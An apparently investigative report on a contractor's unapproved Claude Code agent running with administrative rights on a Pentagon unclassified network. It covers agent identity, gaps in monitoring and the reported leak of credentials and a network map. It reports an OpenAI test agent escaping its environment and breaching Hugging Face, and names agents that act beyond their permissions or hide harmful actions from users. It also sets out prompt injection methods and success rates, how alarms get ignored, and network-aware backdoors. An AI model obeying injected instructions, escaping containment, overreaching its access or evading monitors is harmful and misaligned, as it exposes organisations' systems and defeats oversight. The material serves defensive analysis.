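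NIST's 2025 identity guidelines cover people but not logins between machines. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents working together. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a demonstration project. It asked companies how an agent should prove its identity, how it should show on whose behalf it acts, and how logs could tie its actions to a person.

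In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to give each agent a verified identity, short-lived credentials and only the access it needs, and to have people approve actions with serious consequences. The advice doesn't bind defense contractors.

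Much of the technology for recording that an agent is acting for a user already exists. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program impersonates a user when the two can't be told apart, and acts by delegation when it keeps its own identity and the record shows that it acts for the user. By this definition, the employee's agent was impersonating the employee, even though the employee had invited it to.

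Under delegation, the log entry for the server test-15 would list an account such as "agent-4471", and a new field would show that it was acting for j.doe. Its rights might cover two small servers in the test area and expire at 11:00. If the agent sent its credential to an outside website at 10:31, a thief could do little with it and would have only 29 minutes to use it, whereas a leaked password works until somebody changes it.

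Anthropic does some of this in the version of Claude Code that runs on its own servers. The agent there never holds the user's real credential for GitHub, the site where many developers store code. Anthropic says the agent gets a limited credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges for the real one, and can upload changes only to the branch it is working on.

Giving each agent its own identity would take a lot of work at the scale of the Defense Department. If a thousand developers each run five agents, somebody has to create, assign and eventually delete five thousand identities. Older systems may recognise only people with smart cards, which a program can't use in the intended way, so each of those systems would need an upgrade or an exception.

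An agent's rights are also hard to set in advance, because it often finds out what it needs as it works. If the rights are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and the user gets into the habit of saying yes. Making them broad enough to avoid this removes much of the benefit of limiting them.

A separate identity also doesn't show why the agent did something. The log would list the agent and the employee, but the instruction might have come from a web page the agent had read. Many teams also require a second person to approve each code change. With separate identities, an employee who approved their own agent's change would appear to be that second person, unless the system links the agent to the employee.

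The scheme covers only registered agents, which is its main limit in a case like this. An employee who connects a personal account without permission is unlikely to register the agent first. The Department would still need to control software and connections to stop unregistered agents from working from a person's account. An approved agent that does the job well would probably help more than another rule, because it would remove most of the reason to bring a private one. Nobody has said publicly whether the employee had access to an approved coding agent on this system.

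## The two months: what monitoring could have seen

Nobody has said publicly which monitoring ran on this system or why the access took two months to find. The monitoring may have raised no alarm, or it may have raised one that nobody followed up. The published accounts are consistent with both. Constantin writes that NIPRNet has heavy security but names none of the checks. *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian retelling of WIRED's report, adds only that people found the access after two months and then fixed the problem.

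Large organisations normally have several checks that could detect an unapproved agent: device security software, outbound traffic controls, data-loss checks, cloud audit logs, administrator monitoring and code review. Each records a different part of the agent's work.

Much of the public evidence on how such checks perform at the Department comes from its inspector general, an internal watchdog known as DoD OIG or, since the Department's 2025 name change, DoW OIG. In a summary of 12 audits issued between March 2019 and May 2026, DoW OIG (2026) counted more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments and more than 3.2 million connected devices. The audits produced 41 recommendations on finding and fixing software flaws, six of which were still open. The summary gives no results for data-loss checks, cloud logs or code review, so there is less evidence on those.

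### Software on the device

Security software on a laptop or server records which programs start, what started them, which files they open and where they connect. A coding agent appears in these records as the program itself, a settings folder and a long series of commands with the same parent program. An agent can run dozens of commands a minute with nobody at the keyboard, while a developer typing by hand runs a few at most.

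Anyone who looked for Claude Code would therefore find it easily. But this kind of software mainly looks for malware, and Claude Code is a commercial product that many developers use legitimately. Unless an administrator has marked it as unwanted, it will probably run without triggering an alarm.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, a yearly review by Google's incident-response company, recommends giving staff a fixed set of approved tools so that anything else stands out. It also describes malware called QUIETVAULT that searched infected machines for AI command-line tools and used one to look for access tokens. An intruder could similarly make use of an unapproved agent already on a machine.

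The agent may also have worked where no security software was running. It created servers, and a new server has security software only if whoever builds it includes it. Many organisations use a standard server template that includes the software, but an administrator can often choose another. If the agent ran on an Accenture laptop, any alarm would probably have gone to Accenture's security staff first.

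The audits give some reason to doubt this layer. DoD OIG's *DoD’s Policies Procedures and Practices for Information Security Management of Covered Systems* (2016) listed Department policies on software inventories, monitoring and threat detection but did not check whether they worked. HSToday's *OIG* reports that DoD OIG later found that the parts of the Department it examined had applied required security controls inconsistently during the move to telework in 2020.

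According to DoW OIG, contractors holding Department information had failed to find and fix software flaws in time, although their contracts required it. DISA had offered staff unmanaged messaging and social media apps with known flaws. These findings concern flawed software rather than unapproved software, but finding either begins with knowing which programs are on which machines. DoW OIG's yearly reviews also cover scanning and patching, though the results are blacked out in the published summary.

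### Outbound traffic

Each exchange between Claude Code and its model crosses the network's boundary. Encryption hides the text, but a sensor at the gateway can usually record which service a machine contacts, when, and how much data passes in each direction.

The direction of the traffic is informative because the program resends the earlier conversation in every round. If each round adds 5 kilobytes and a task takes 40 rounds, the last request carries 200 kilobytes and the whole task sends about 4.1 megabytes. If the model's replies average 1 kilobyte, only 40 kilobytes come back, about a hundredth as much. Ordinary web browsing mostly downloads more than it uploads. But developers also upload code and copy files to servers all day, so a large upload would not be suspicious in itself.

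The traffic's destination would be a clearer sign. The Department had used its approved version of Claude through other companies' platforms, so steady traffic from NIPRNet to Anthropic's own servers would probably have been unusual even before the ban. An alarm for all AI use would go off too often to be useful, since the Department's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.7 million users since December 2025, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion piece. An alarm for one company's addresses would go off much less often. According to DISA's old description, its web filter already checked the addresses users requested, so this alarm would have needed no new technology.

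The best-known audit of this layer, from June 2019, examined the Joint Regional Security Stacks, sets of equipment that inspect traffic at regional points on the Department's networks. Federal News Network reported that the $2.2 billion system was still not meeting many of its main objectives after more than five years. The inspector general blamed poorly planned requirements and too little training for the people who used it. Department officials replied that the findings were based on outdated information.

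The Department is introducing newer defences, including Thunderdome, which is due to be ready by 2027, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-163*. The agent therefore ran during a changeover, and it isn't known whether old or new equipment covered its route.

Monitoring equipment also needs staff who can recognise what it shows. *Cyber Assessment Program*, a review for fiscal 2021 by the Department's testing office (DOT&E), warned that units without realistic training would be unable to detect cyberattacks quickly. An agent with a valid login would be harder to detect than most cyberattacks, because there is no attack to recognise.

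### Data-loss checks

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing text, typically for markings such as "CUI", strings formatted like a known type of key, and passages that match protected files. The software must read the text on the device before it is encrypted, or the organisation must decrypt the traffic at its network boundary.

Such checks are harder to apply to coding agents. A person who leaks a document usually attaches the whole file, but an agent sends pieces of files inside a long message, mixed with instructions and error output. The piece the agent read may not include the marking at the top of the page. Source code and server settings may have no marking, even when they should.

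Software can reliably find many cloud keys because they have a fixed length and a recognisable beginning. Passwords are harder to find because they can be almost any string, and a program full of variable names contains thousands of strings that could be passwords.

### The uploads to ChatGPT at CISA

A data-loss alarm apparently did work at another US agency in 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala was then acting director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Four unnamed DHS officials told Politico that Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT that summer. Slashdot's *US Cyber Defense Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files* (2026), which quotes the opening of Politico's report, says the uploads set off several automated warnings designed to stop theft or accidental disclosure. None of the documents was classified, but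 they were marked "for official use only".

TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala asked for an exception soon after arriving in May and received one. According to the article, sensors flagged uploads in August, with several alerts in the first week. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but their conclusions are not public.

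CISA disputes part of this account. Its spokesperson said Gottumukkala had permission, with DHS controls in place, and last used ChatGPT in mid-July, which doesn't fit with alerts in August. In February 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2026) asked CISA whether the allegations were accurate and requested the review's findings.

If the officials are right, the most important difference from the Pentagon case was probably the block on ChatGPT. Somebody had already decided to control access to it, and very few people at CISA could reach it, so any upload there was unusual. The marking on the documents may also have helped, since software can search for those words, but the accounts don't say whether the sensors reacted to the text, the destination or both. CISA also knew who had the exception, so it didn't have to work out who was behind the traffic.

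As far as anyone knows, the employee's agent had none of these features. It sent fragments of code and command output, nobody had approved it, and there is no public sign that the Department blocked Anthropic's addresses on the agent's route.

The CISA alarm recorded uploads that the exception had made possible, but apparently didn't stop them, since the officials describe repeated warnings. A similar alarm at the Department might have shortened the two months to a few days, but some material would still have left on the first day.

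### Cloud audit logs

The agent reportedly created cloud servers, and cloud providers normally log every request to create one. A single log entry wouldn't show whether the agent or the employee made the request, but a series of entries might. When a cloud provider refuses a request, a person usually stops to read the error message, while an agent may try three or four variants within a minute. An account that produces many refusals in quick succession, at all hours, would be worth investigating.

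Refused requests could have exposed the agent only if the account lacked some rights. If the account had broad administrative access, as the sources say, the provider would have granted almost everything the agent asked for, leaving few refusals to notice.

Billing records are a cruder source. Agents can leave test servers running after a task, and the charges eventually appear on a bill, but a few extra servers would be easy to miss on a platform that serves several agencies.

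All this assumes that somebody examines the logs or has written rules that search them automatically. Logs are excellent evidence of what an account did, but investigators often open them only after something has gone wrong. How often anyone examined this system's logs is unknown.

### Monitoring of privileged users

Administrators can do more damage than other users, so some organisations record their work in detail, including what they type and what is on their screens. Perhaps the most distinctive trace would be a recording of the employee typing one request in plain English, followed by dozens of commands that nobody typed. Scripts also run commands that nobody types, but they run the same ones each time, while an agent chooses each command based on the result of the last one.

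The Department probably did not have to record anyone in this way on NIPRNet, because the network is unclassified. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, traces the duty to a 2012 White House memorandum that told agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks. *GAO on Insider Threats*, an excerpt from a report by Congress's audit office, gives the standard as covering "all classified networks". The Department's instruction on insider threats, DoD (2024), repeats the limit to classified networks.

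There may be an exception to this limit. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the government's insider threat task force, takes its definition of user activity monitoring from a 2014 directive on protecting "national security systems". The employee's system may be one of these, but nobody has confirmed that, or that user activity monitoring was in place. The Department was also free to monitor NIPRNet more closely than the minimum standard required.

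DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, quotes an official named Gray as saying that most insider threat cases are on the unclassified side. That must partly reflect how many people use the unclassified network, but it still means that mandatory monitoring is concentrated on the classified side, where there are fewer cases.

The audits found gaps even on the networks that the standard does cover:

- DoD OIG (2015) found that the military services did not yet fully meet the insider threat standards, partly because they lacked guidance and consistent resources from the Department.
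- FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported on a declassified audit of the National Security Agency, which had planned 40 measures to control privileged access after Edward Snowden's leaks. The auditors examined seven of them and found that the agency had not put all of them fully into practice.
- In a summary covering July 2018 to June 2019, DoD OIG reported that the Department had not set policies to carry out the minimum standards.

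These findings are between seven and eleven years old, and the Department may have dealt with them since. But they show that agencies took years to put required monitoring into practice, even though they had more reason than most to hurry.

### One agent among 10,000 developers

Behavioural monitoring has a further difficulty, even if the Department had installed everything correctly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends software that learns what is normal and flags departures from it, but developers routinely depart from normal when they start new projects, work through the night before a deadline or try unfamiliar tools.

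Suppose 10,000 developers use a platform and one of them runs an unapproved agent. The monitoring software assesses every developer once a day. It flags the agent on 90 percent of days, which is very good, and wrongly flags each of the other developers on 1 percent of days. These numbers are invented.

On a typical day the software produces 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false alarms, and on average 0.9 real ones. The chance that a particular alarm is real is therefore:

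0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009, or about 1 in 112.

If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the day's alarms take more than 33 hours, which is full-time work for four people. In two months, or about 42 working days, they would check some 4,200 false alarms. They might understandably start closing them quickly.

Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. Even at 100 percent, only about 1 in 101 alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At one false alarm per 10,000 developers per day, nearly half the alarms would be real.

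The two months should also have made the agent easier to catch, because it kept triggering alarms. If analysts ignored single alarms and checked only developers who triggered three or more in a five-day week, they would have a 99 percent chance of catching the agent in its first week. They would flag an innocent developer only about once every ten weeks. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random.

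In practice, however, false alarms tend to come from the same people, such as developers who run large automated jobs every night. If the same 100 developers trigger an alarm every day, the agent's user is one of 101 people flagged, and the weekly rule no longer helps. Analysts usually check such people once and add an exception for them. An administrator running the agent could truthfully say "that's my automation," and the exception would then cover the agent for as long as it ran.

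For this reason, a narrow check, such as an alarm for connections to Anthropic's own servers, would probably have been more useful here than a sophisticated one.

### Review of code

Finally, somebody might have noticed the agent in the code. The most obvious sign would be volume. A developer who suddenly goes from submitting a few small changes a day to submitting thirty has probably changed jobs or started using a new tool.

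Many teams run static application security testing, which scans code for flaws without running it, before a person reads a change. The scanner traces how data moves through the program and looks for known types of mistake. For instance, it might find text from a web form going directly into a database command, which could let an attacker type commands into the form. Scanners are good at finding such mistakes because they look similar in every program.

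A deliberate backdoor can be valid code with no apparent mistake. For example, a function that decides who may open a file could have one extra line that also admits an account called "maint-2". Many programs have legitimate lines like it, and without a list of who should have access, the scanner cannot identify this one as a backdoor. Jake Williams described this weakness to WIRED. It applies whether a person, an agent or an intruder with stolen credentials wrote the line.

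A careful human reviewer could ask why "maint-2" needs access. But if a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, a colleague's 200 lines take 40 minutes, while 2,000 lines from that colleague's agent take nearly seven hours. Most teams would not set aside the extra six hours, so the reviewer would read faster or rely more on the scanner.

A second article by 商傳媒 adds Williams's points that it is almost impossible to know where an AI agent's code comes from or what reasoning produced it, and that much of the code companies use to train AI models contains flaws, which the models may repeat. The article needs some caution because it also says that the agent could reach the secret network, SIPRNet. The other retellings don't include this claim, and it may be a misreading of Williams's warning that code can move there from NIPRNet.

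Williams's first point is perhaps too strong for Claude Code, because a reviewer with its session records could see the request and the steps that followed.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

商傳媒 compares the case with a 2025 dispute over people who supervised work they couldn't judge. That July, ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Department's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, just below classified. The Department required people with access to such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the commands for the engineers.

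An engineer in China would take on a repair, meet an escort on a video call and send the commands, which the escort then pasted into the Department's system. Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One staffing company advertised the escort job from $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the scheme agreed that an escort would not recognise a harmful script if it had an ordinary name.

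Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme, said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the Department. It also identified ASM Research, an Accenture subsidiary, as one of the companies that employed escorts, though nothing connects that work with the Claude Code case.

ProPublica reported that in August 2025 Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. The Department issued new rules for cloud providers in September. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025), escorts must now understand the technology they give access to, and logs must identify the escort and the engineer and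 record the commands and changed settings.

Such a log would have been useful in the Accenture case, since it distinguishes the person who holds the login from whoever decides how to use it. But the rule's wording, as reported, covers foreign engineers working for cloud providers, not an American contractor's software agent.

As with the escorts, somebody with a valid login passed on work from a source that the Department had not cleared, but the weak point was different. A team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from China, so each had only a handful or perhaps a couple of dozen, and the main problem was lack of skill. The Accenture employee may have been able to judge the agent's code, but could hardly have read all of it if the agent worked at its usual speed. The qualified escorts that the new rules require would also have too much to read if they supervised agents.

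### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

Intruders often stay in a network for longer than two months. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it. In the cases it investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. The agent's stay of about 60 days was about four times the overall median and half the median for espionage.

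The North Korean workers are the closest match in these figures. They have real accounts, do real programming work and look like ordinary staff in most logs. If organisations typically take four months to notice that a stranger is using a colleague's account, it is not surprising that a program using one went unnoticed for two months.

The comparison is imperfect for several reasons. Mandiant counts only cases it investigated, so it misses incidents that nobody discovered or that a company handled itself. The overall median is also shorter because attackers often announce themselves. They told the victim about the intrusion in 14 percent of all cases and 44 percent of those with ransomware, whereas the agent was not seeking a ransom. On the other hand, spies work hard to hide, and there is no suggestion that the agent did. It apparently ran under its own name and did what its user asked.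 The two-month figure is also approximate and comes from anonymous sources.

In a more recent case, in July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and spent days moving through its systems. For *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Nextgov/FCW asked former officials and security experts in August whether the same could happen to a federal agency. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds at seven out of ten. Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast pointed to contractors' employees who have access to both commercial and government systems.

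Most of the experts interviewed thought existing defences would still apply, because the agent they were discussing had used familiar methods such as stealing credentials and gaining extra permissions. That reasoning is less reassuring for the Pentagon case, where the agent did not need to steal anything to get in. The Pentagon agent may already have been running when the experts gave these interviews.

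The length of the agent's stay also affects how much anyone can learn afterwards. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs and considers it too short for long intrusions. If this system followed that practice, the logs still covered the agent's first day when somebody found the agent, but the entries from its first days would start to disappear about a month later.

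## The reported transfer of passwords and a network map

Investigators would need those logs most to examine the transfer. WIRED reported that the agent "appears" to have sent the employee's login credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. Bot Mutiny stresses that this wording is not a confirmed finding. WIRED withheld the site's name to avoid exposing the system to further risk. According to 凤凰网, the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to outside tools, but no account identifies the task it was working on.

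The reports are also vague about the contents. They list "login credentials" and "passwords" separately, so the passwords may have belonged to other accounts or programs, and the agent may have come across them in files. Nobody has described the map. It may have been a text file rather than a drawing, since developers who create cloud servers often keep files that list the servers, their addresses and the connections between them. My guess is that it more likely showed the part of the network around this system than all of NIPRNet, because someone who administers one system would not normally have a map of the whole network.

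### The NIST listing

According to WIRED, NIST had also given the website a high-risk rating. The reason was a flaw through which attackers could pass their own commands to a coding agent and obtain login details. NIST doesn't normally rate websites. The description sounds like an entry in its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, although none of the retellings names the database.

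An entry begins when somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the product's maker or to another organisation that can assign it a number in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The entry then goes into NIST's database, where analysts may add the type of flaw, the affected versions and a severity score. The organisation that assigned the number can also supply a score, so a "high" rating in the database isn't always NIST's own judgement.

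The score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the scoring system, which is still widely used, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". The formula combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the data. Ease of exploitation depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, needs an account, or needs the victim to do something.

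A hypothetical flaw lets any stranger on the internet read all of a program's secrets but change nothing. The damage contributes about 3.60 points to the score. If the victim doesn't have to do anything, ease of exploitation adds about 3.89, and the formula rounds the total of 7.49 up to 7.5, or "high". If the victim must first open a certain page, ease of exploitation adds only about 2.84, and the total rounds up to 6.5, or "medium".

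The basic score from this calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the flaw. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which contains well over a thousand entries, compared with more than 300,000 in NIST's database. Even an entry in CISA's catalogue would show only that the flaw had been used in an attack somewhere.

The listing also doesn't show that the site was still vulnerable when the agent used it. Makers often fix a flaw before it is made public, and nobody has said whether that happened here. 商傳媒 reports that there is no public evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw in this incident. The listing does suggest that the Department missed a chance to block the site with its outbound traffic controls, since a public warning would have given it a reason to do so. This assumes the warning came before the transfer. The retellings imply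 that it did by using the word "previously", but no published date confirms it.

### How prompt injection works

The reported flaw is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, explain that the model has no reliable way to tell the two apart. For example, an agent might look up an error message on a web page that contains an instruction addressed to AI agents. That instruction reaches the model in much the same form as the user's request, and the model may ignore it, warn the user about it or follow it.

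A case that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub shows how this can threaten credentials. The project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses an AI agent to look for duplicate bug reports. In July 2026 somebody filed a bug report with the project that looked ordinary but included a comment that GitHub hides from people and passes on to agents. The comment contained instructions for the agent to copy the project's access token to a place where later steps could reveal it.

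Attacks like this have worked in demonstrations. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier research that extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, using only the titles of proposed code changes and comments on bug reports.

### How often coding agents follow injected instructions

Measured success rates range from zero to 84 percent. Much of that spread comes from the design of the tests.

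The highest figures are in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), which reports tests of the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers put the injected instructions in a rule file, where developers write standing instructions for the assistant. They gave the assistant a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 injections, success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. Rule files are among the best places for an attacker to put instructions, because the assistant is supposed to follow what they contain.

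*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer models and put the instructions in less privileged places, a software project's configuration and test files. It also varied the wording of the user's request. When users asked the agent to run the project's tests, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the injected instructions in 40 to 51 percent of attempts, depending on the wording. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 10 to 13 percent. When the task was to prepare the software environment, the ranges were 18 to 38 percent for Codex and 5 to 14 percent for Claude Code, and both agents followed the instructions most often when the request was vague and full of typos.

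How often the model followed the instructions depended heavily on the program around it. With the plainest request to run tests, GPT-5.4 followed them 51 percent of the time in Codex but only 12 percent in OpenCode, another coding agent. Claude Code warned the user in 39 percent of the plainly worded environment tasks but in fewer than 8 percent of the plainly worded test runs, so an employee couldn't rely on being warned of an attempt.

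A smaller experiment in *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used 30 cases with malicious instructions in e-mails, files and web pages. Codex with GPT-5.4 followed them in seven cases and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five. That is too few cases to compare the two reliably, and Claude Code's true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 34 percent. Claude Code also completed only 37 percent of the users' own tasks during the attacks, against 70 percent for Codex, so resisting the attacks may have kept it from finishing some of those tasks.

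*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the rates look much lower. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. Across all scenarios, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer, which is harder to achieve than the harmful action alone. But participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a forecast of how often real ones succeed.

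A low rate per attempt gives less protection over two months than it does over an afternoon. If attempts were independent, an agent that follows 0.5 percent of injected instructions and meets 200 of them would follow at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At 8.5 percent, about eleven attempts would be enough for the same probability.

However, an ordinary agent may encounter very few such attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Most of the hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents, but they found 43 attacks, or one for every 3.3 million items. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent and the other four carried out none. The search covered only text that people can't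 see, so it missed attacks written in the open. Somebody who exploits a flaw in a site that agents visit could also reach many agents without leaving anything on GitHub.

None of these tests closely matches the employee's situation. Nobody has said which model the account used, and it may be newer than any model tested. Much of what the agent read was presumably the system's own code, where strangers could not easily plant anything. They would more likely have reached the agent through its work on the internet.

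### Three explanations for the transfer

Cyberpresso's *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose*, another retelling of WIRED's report, says the exact cause of the transfer is unclear. At least three explanations fit the published facts: ordinary use of an outside tool, a mistake by the agent, and an attack.

In ordinary use, an agent troubleshooting a failing server might send the server's settings and latest log to an outside tool. If the settings include a password and the addresses of neighbouring servers, the tool gets those too. The employee may have set up the tool deliberately, without thinking about what would be sent to it. In that case nothing would have malfunctioned, and the error would have been connecting such a tool to this system at all.

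If the transfer was a mistake, the agent sent more data than the task needed or sent it to the wrong place. It could have copied an entire settings file into a request that needed only one line, or used a real password instead of a made-up one. Claude made this sort of mistake inside Anthropic when it chose full administrative control for a read-only job.

If this was an attack, somebody used the listed flaw, or instructions planted elsewhere, to make the agent hand over the credentials. The flaw fits the reported result unusually well, since it was said to allow credential theft through a coding agent. But an attacker would usually want the stolen data sent to their own server, and the accounts mention only the flawed site. That doesn't rule out an attack, because some flaws let an attacker read what other people have sent to a site. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED's source also said only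 that strangers could log in if the third-party software was compromised. A source who knew of an actual attack would probably have said so.

Records from the two months could separate the explanations.

| Record | Ordinary use of a tool | Mistake by the agent | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent read just before the transfer | The user's task and normal results | The user's task, perhaps an error message | Instructions from somebody other than the user |
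| Settings for outside tools | The employee had added this one | No link to this site, or one for a different purpose | Could be either |
| Number of transfers | Many, throughout the two months | One or a few | One or a few, soon after the agent read something new |
| Data sent | What the task involved | More than the task needed | Mainly valuable items, including some unrelated to the task |
| Later logins with the credentials | None by strangers, unless someone got into the site | None by strangers, unless someone got into the site | Likely, and from unfamiliar addresses |

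The agent's session record would be the best single source, because it contains what the model read and the commands it sent to the program. Claude Code normally keeps these records on the user's machine for 30 days, so the earliest ones may have been deleted before anyone found the agent. The employee's memory would be a poor substitute, because an agent can carry out injected instructions and still give a normal-looking answer, as agents did in thousands of the competition's successful attacks.

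Searching the record for suspicious phrases wouldn't settle the matter either. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After filtering, they had 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. Investigators would have to read the raw text of the passages, because the displayed version of a page can omit the relevant part.

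Based on the public evidence, ordinary use or a mistake seems more likely than an attack. Agents routinely send working data to outside tools, and planted instructions appear to be rare. The listed flaw makes an attack more plausible, but it is hard to say by how much without the session record.

### What stolen credentials and a map allow

Even a site that received the passwords innocently could keep them, and a thief could steal them months later. According to 凤凰网, the source told WIRED that it isn't clear what happened to the data or whether the third party still has it.

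The harm a thief could do with the credentials depends on their type. A password is of little use for a login that also requires a smart card. A session token stops working when the session ends, often within hours. A key that programs use to log in is more dangerous because it may work for months, and from any computer unless the cloud provider accepts it only from certain addresses. A thief with administrative access could also create a second account that would still work after the employee's password changed.

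The source warned that somebody might be able to log in "without anyone knowing". This is plausible because an intruder with valid credentials would look like the employee in most logs. The warning holds only if the credentials worked from outside, which nobody has confirmed.

Matt Triner, founder of the Washington IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that the map could "help an attacker understand where the crown jewels are", as Cyberpresso quotes him. The map gives no access by itself, but an intruder already inside the network could use it to go straight to the server that stores the passwords or the code. Without a map, intruders usually have to explore an unfamiliar network by trying addresses and seeing which ones respond, which takes time and is one of the activities that security software detects best.

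A map also stays useful longer than a password. An administrator can replace a password in minutes, but moving servers and changing the connections between them can take months, and few organisations would do it because of a leak that may have harmed nobody. If the map did reach a stranger, it may still be largely accurate.

### How unclassified facts can become classified

An intruder who got into the system could also collect and combine its contents, the danger that Jake Williams described to WIRED. US classification rules cover this danger in Executive Order 13526, from 2009, which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That link must itself qualify for classification and must not be apparent from the separate items.

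The second condition keeps the rule from covering every large collection of documents. A thousand maintenance reports might become secret if, read together, they showed that a certain base always runs short of a certain part in winter, but not just because there are a thousand of them.

In practice, nobody can check all the combinations. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Officials can review each document before release and still miss what two of them reveal together. Software that scans outgoing text has the same difficulty, since each item looks acceptable on its own.

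Such combinations are more likely on a system that several agencies share, as this one reportedly is. Cyberpresso also lists the exact locations and quantities of radioactive material as examples of what CUI can cover. The map may be a compilation too, since a list of which agencies' servers connect to each other might show which agencies work together, even though the name of one server reveals very little.

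The reported transfer included credentials and a map, and no account mentions the documents in the system. The aggregation problem could have caused harm only if somebody had used the credentials to get in and collect the documents, or if the map was sensitive enough by itself.

### Altered code on the classified networks

Williams also warned about tools that developers test on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. According to Cyberpresso, Williams said that if an intruder altered such a tool, the code could run normally on NIPRNet and then "do something malicious and undisclosed in a SIPR network".

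A program can do this by checking which network it is on. It might look for a server name that exists only on the classified network and behave normally until it finds that name. Tests on NIPRNet would then show the tool working properly, and static security testing might also miss the backdoor.

For the scenario to succeed, though, a whole series of things would have to go right for the intruder:

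1. The credentials reach somebody hostile while they still work.
2. That person gets into the system from outside.
3. The system contains a tool that will move to a classified network, and the account can change it.
4. The change gets past the reviewers and the scanners.
5. Somebody transfers that version of the tool.
6. The code does something useful to the intruder without a connection to the internet.

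The last step is difficult because a backdoor on an isolated network can't send files directly to the attacker. It could damage data or make a system fail at a chosen moment, but to steal secrets it would need another way to get them out, such as hiding them in files that staff later move to an unclassified network.

Attackers have managed most of these steps before. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had put a backdoor into network management software from the US company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed an update containing the backdoor, which stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, reached isolated equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges there without a live connection to its makers. Both operations took skilled teams, probably working for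 governments, a great deal of preparation. Such teams would also be the most interested in a system that US intelligence agencies use.

Williams called the scenario "100 percent possible", which means it could happen but doesn't indicate how likely it is. Nobody has said publicly whether this system held any tools on their way to SIPRNet or JWICS, so the third step is unconfirmed.

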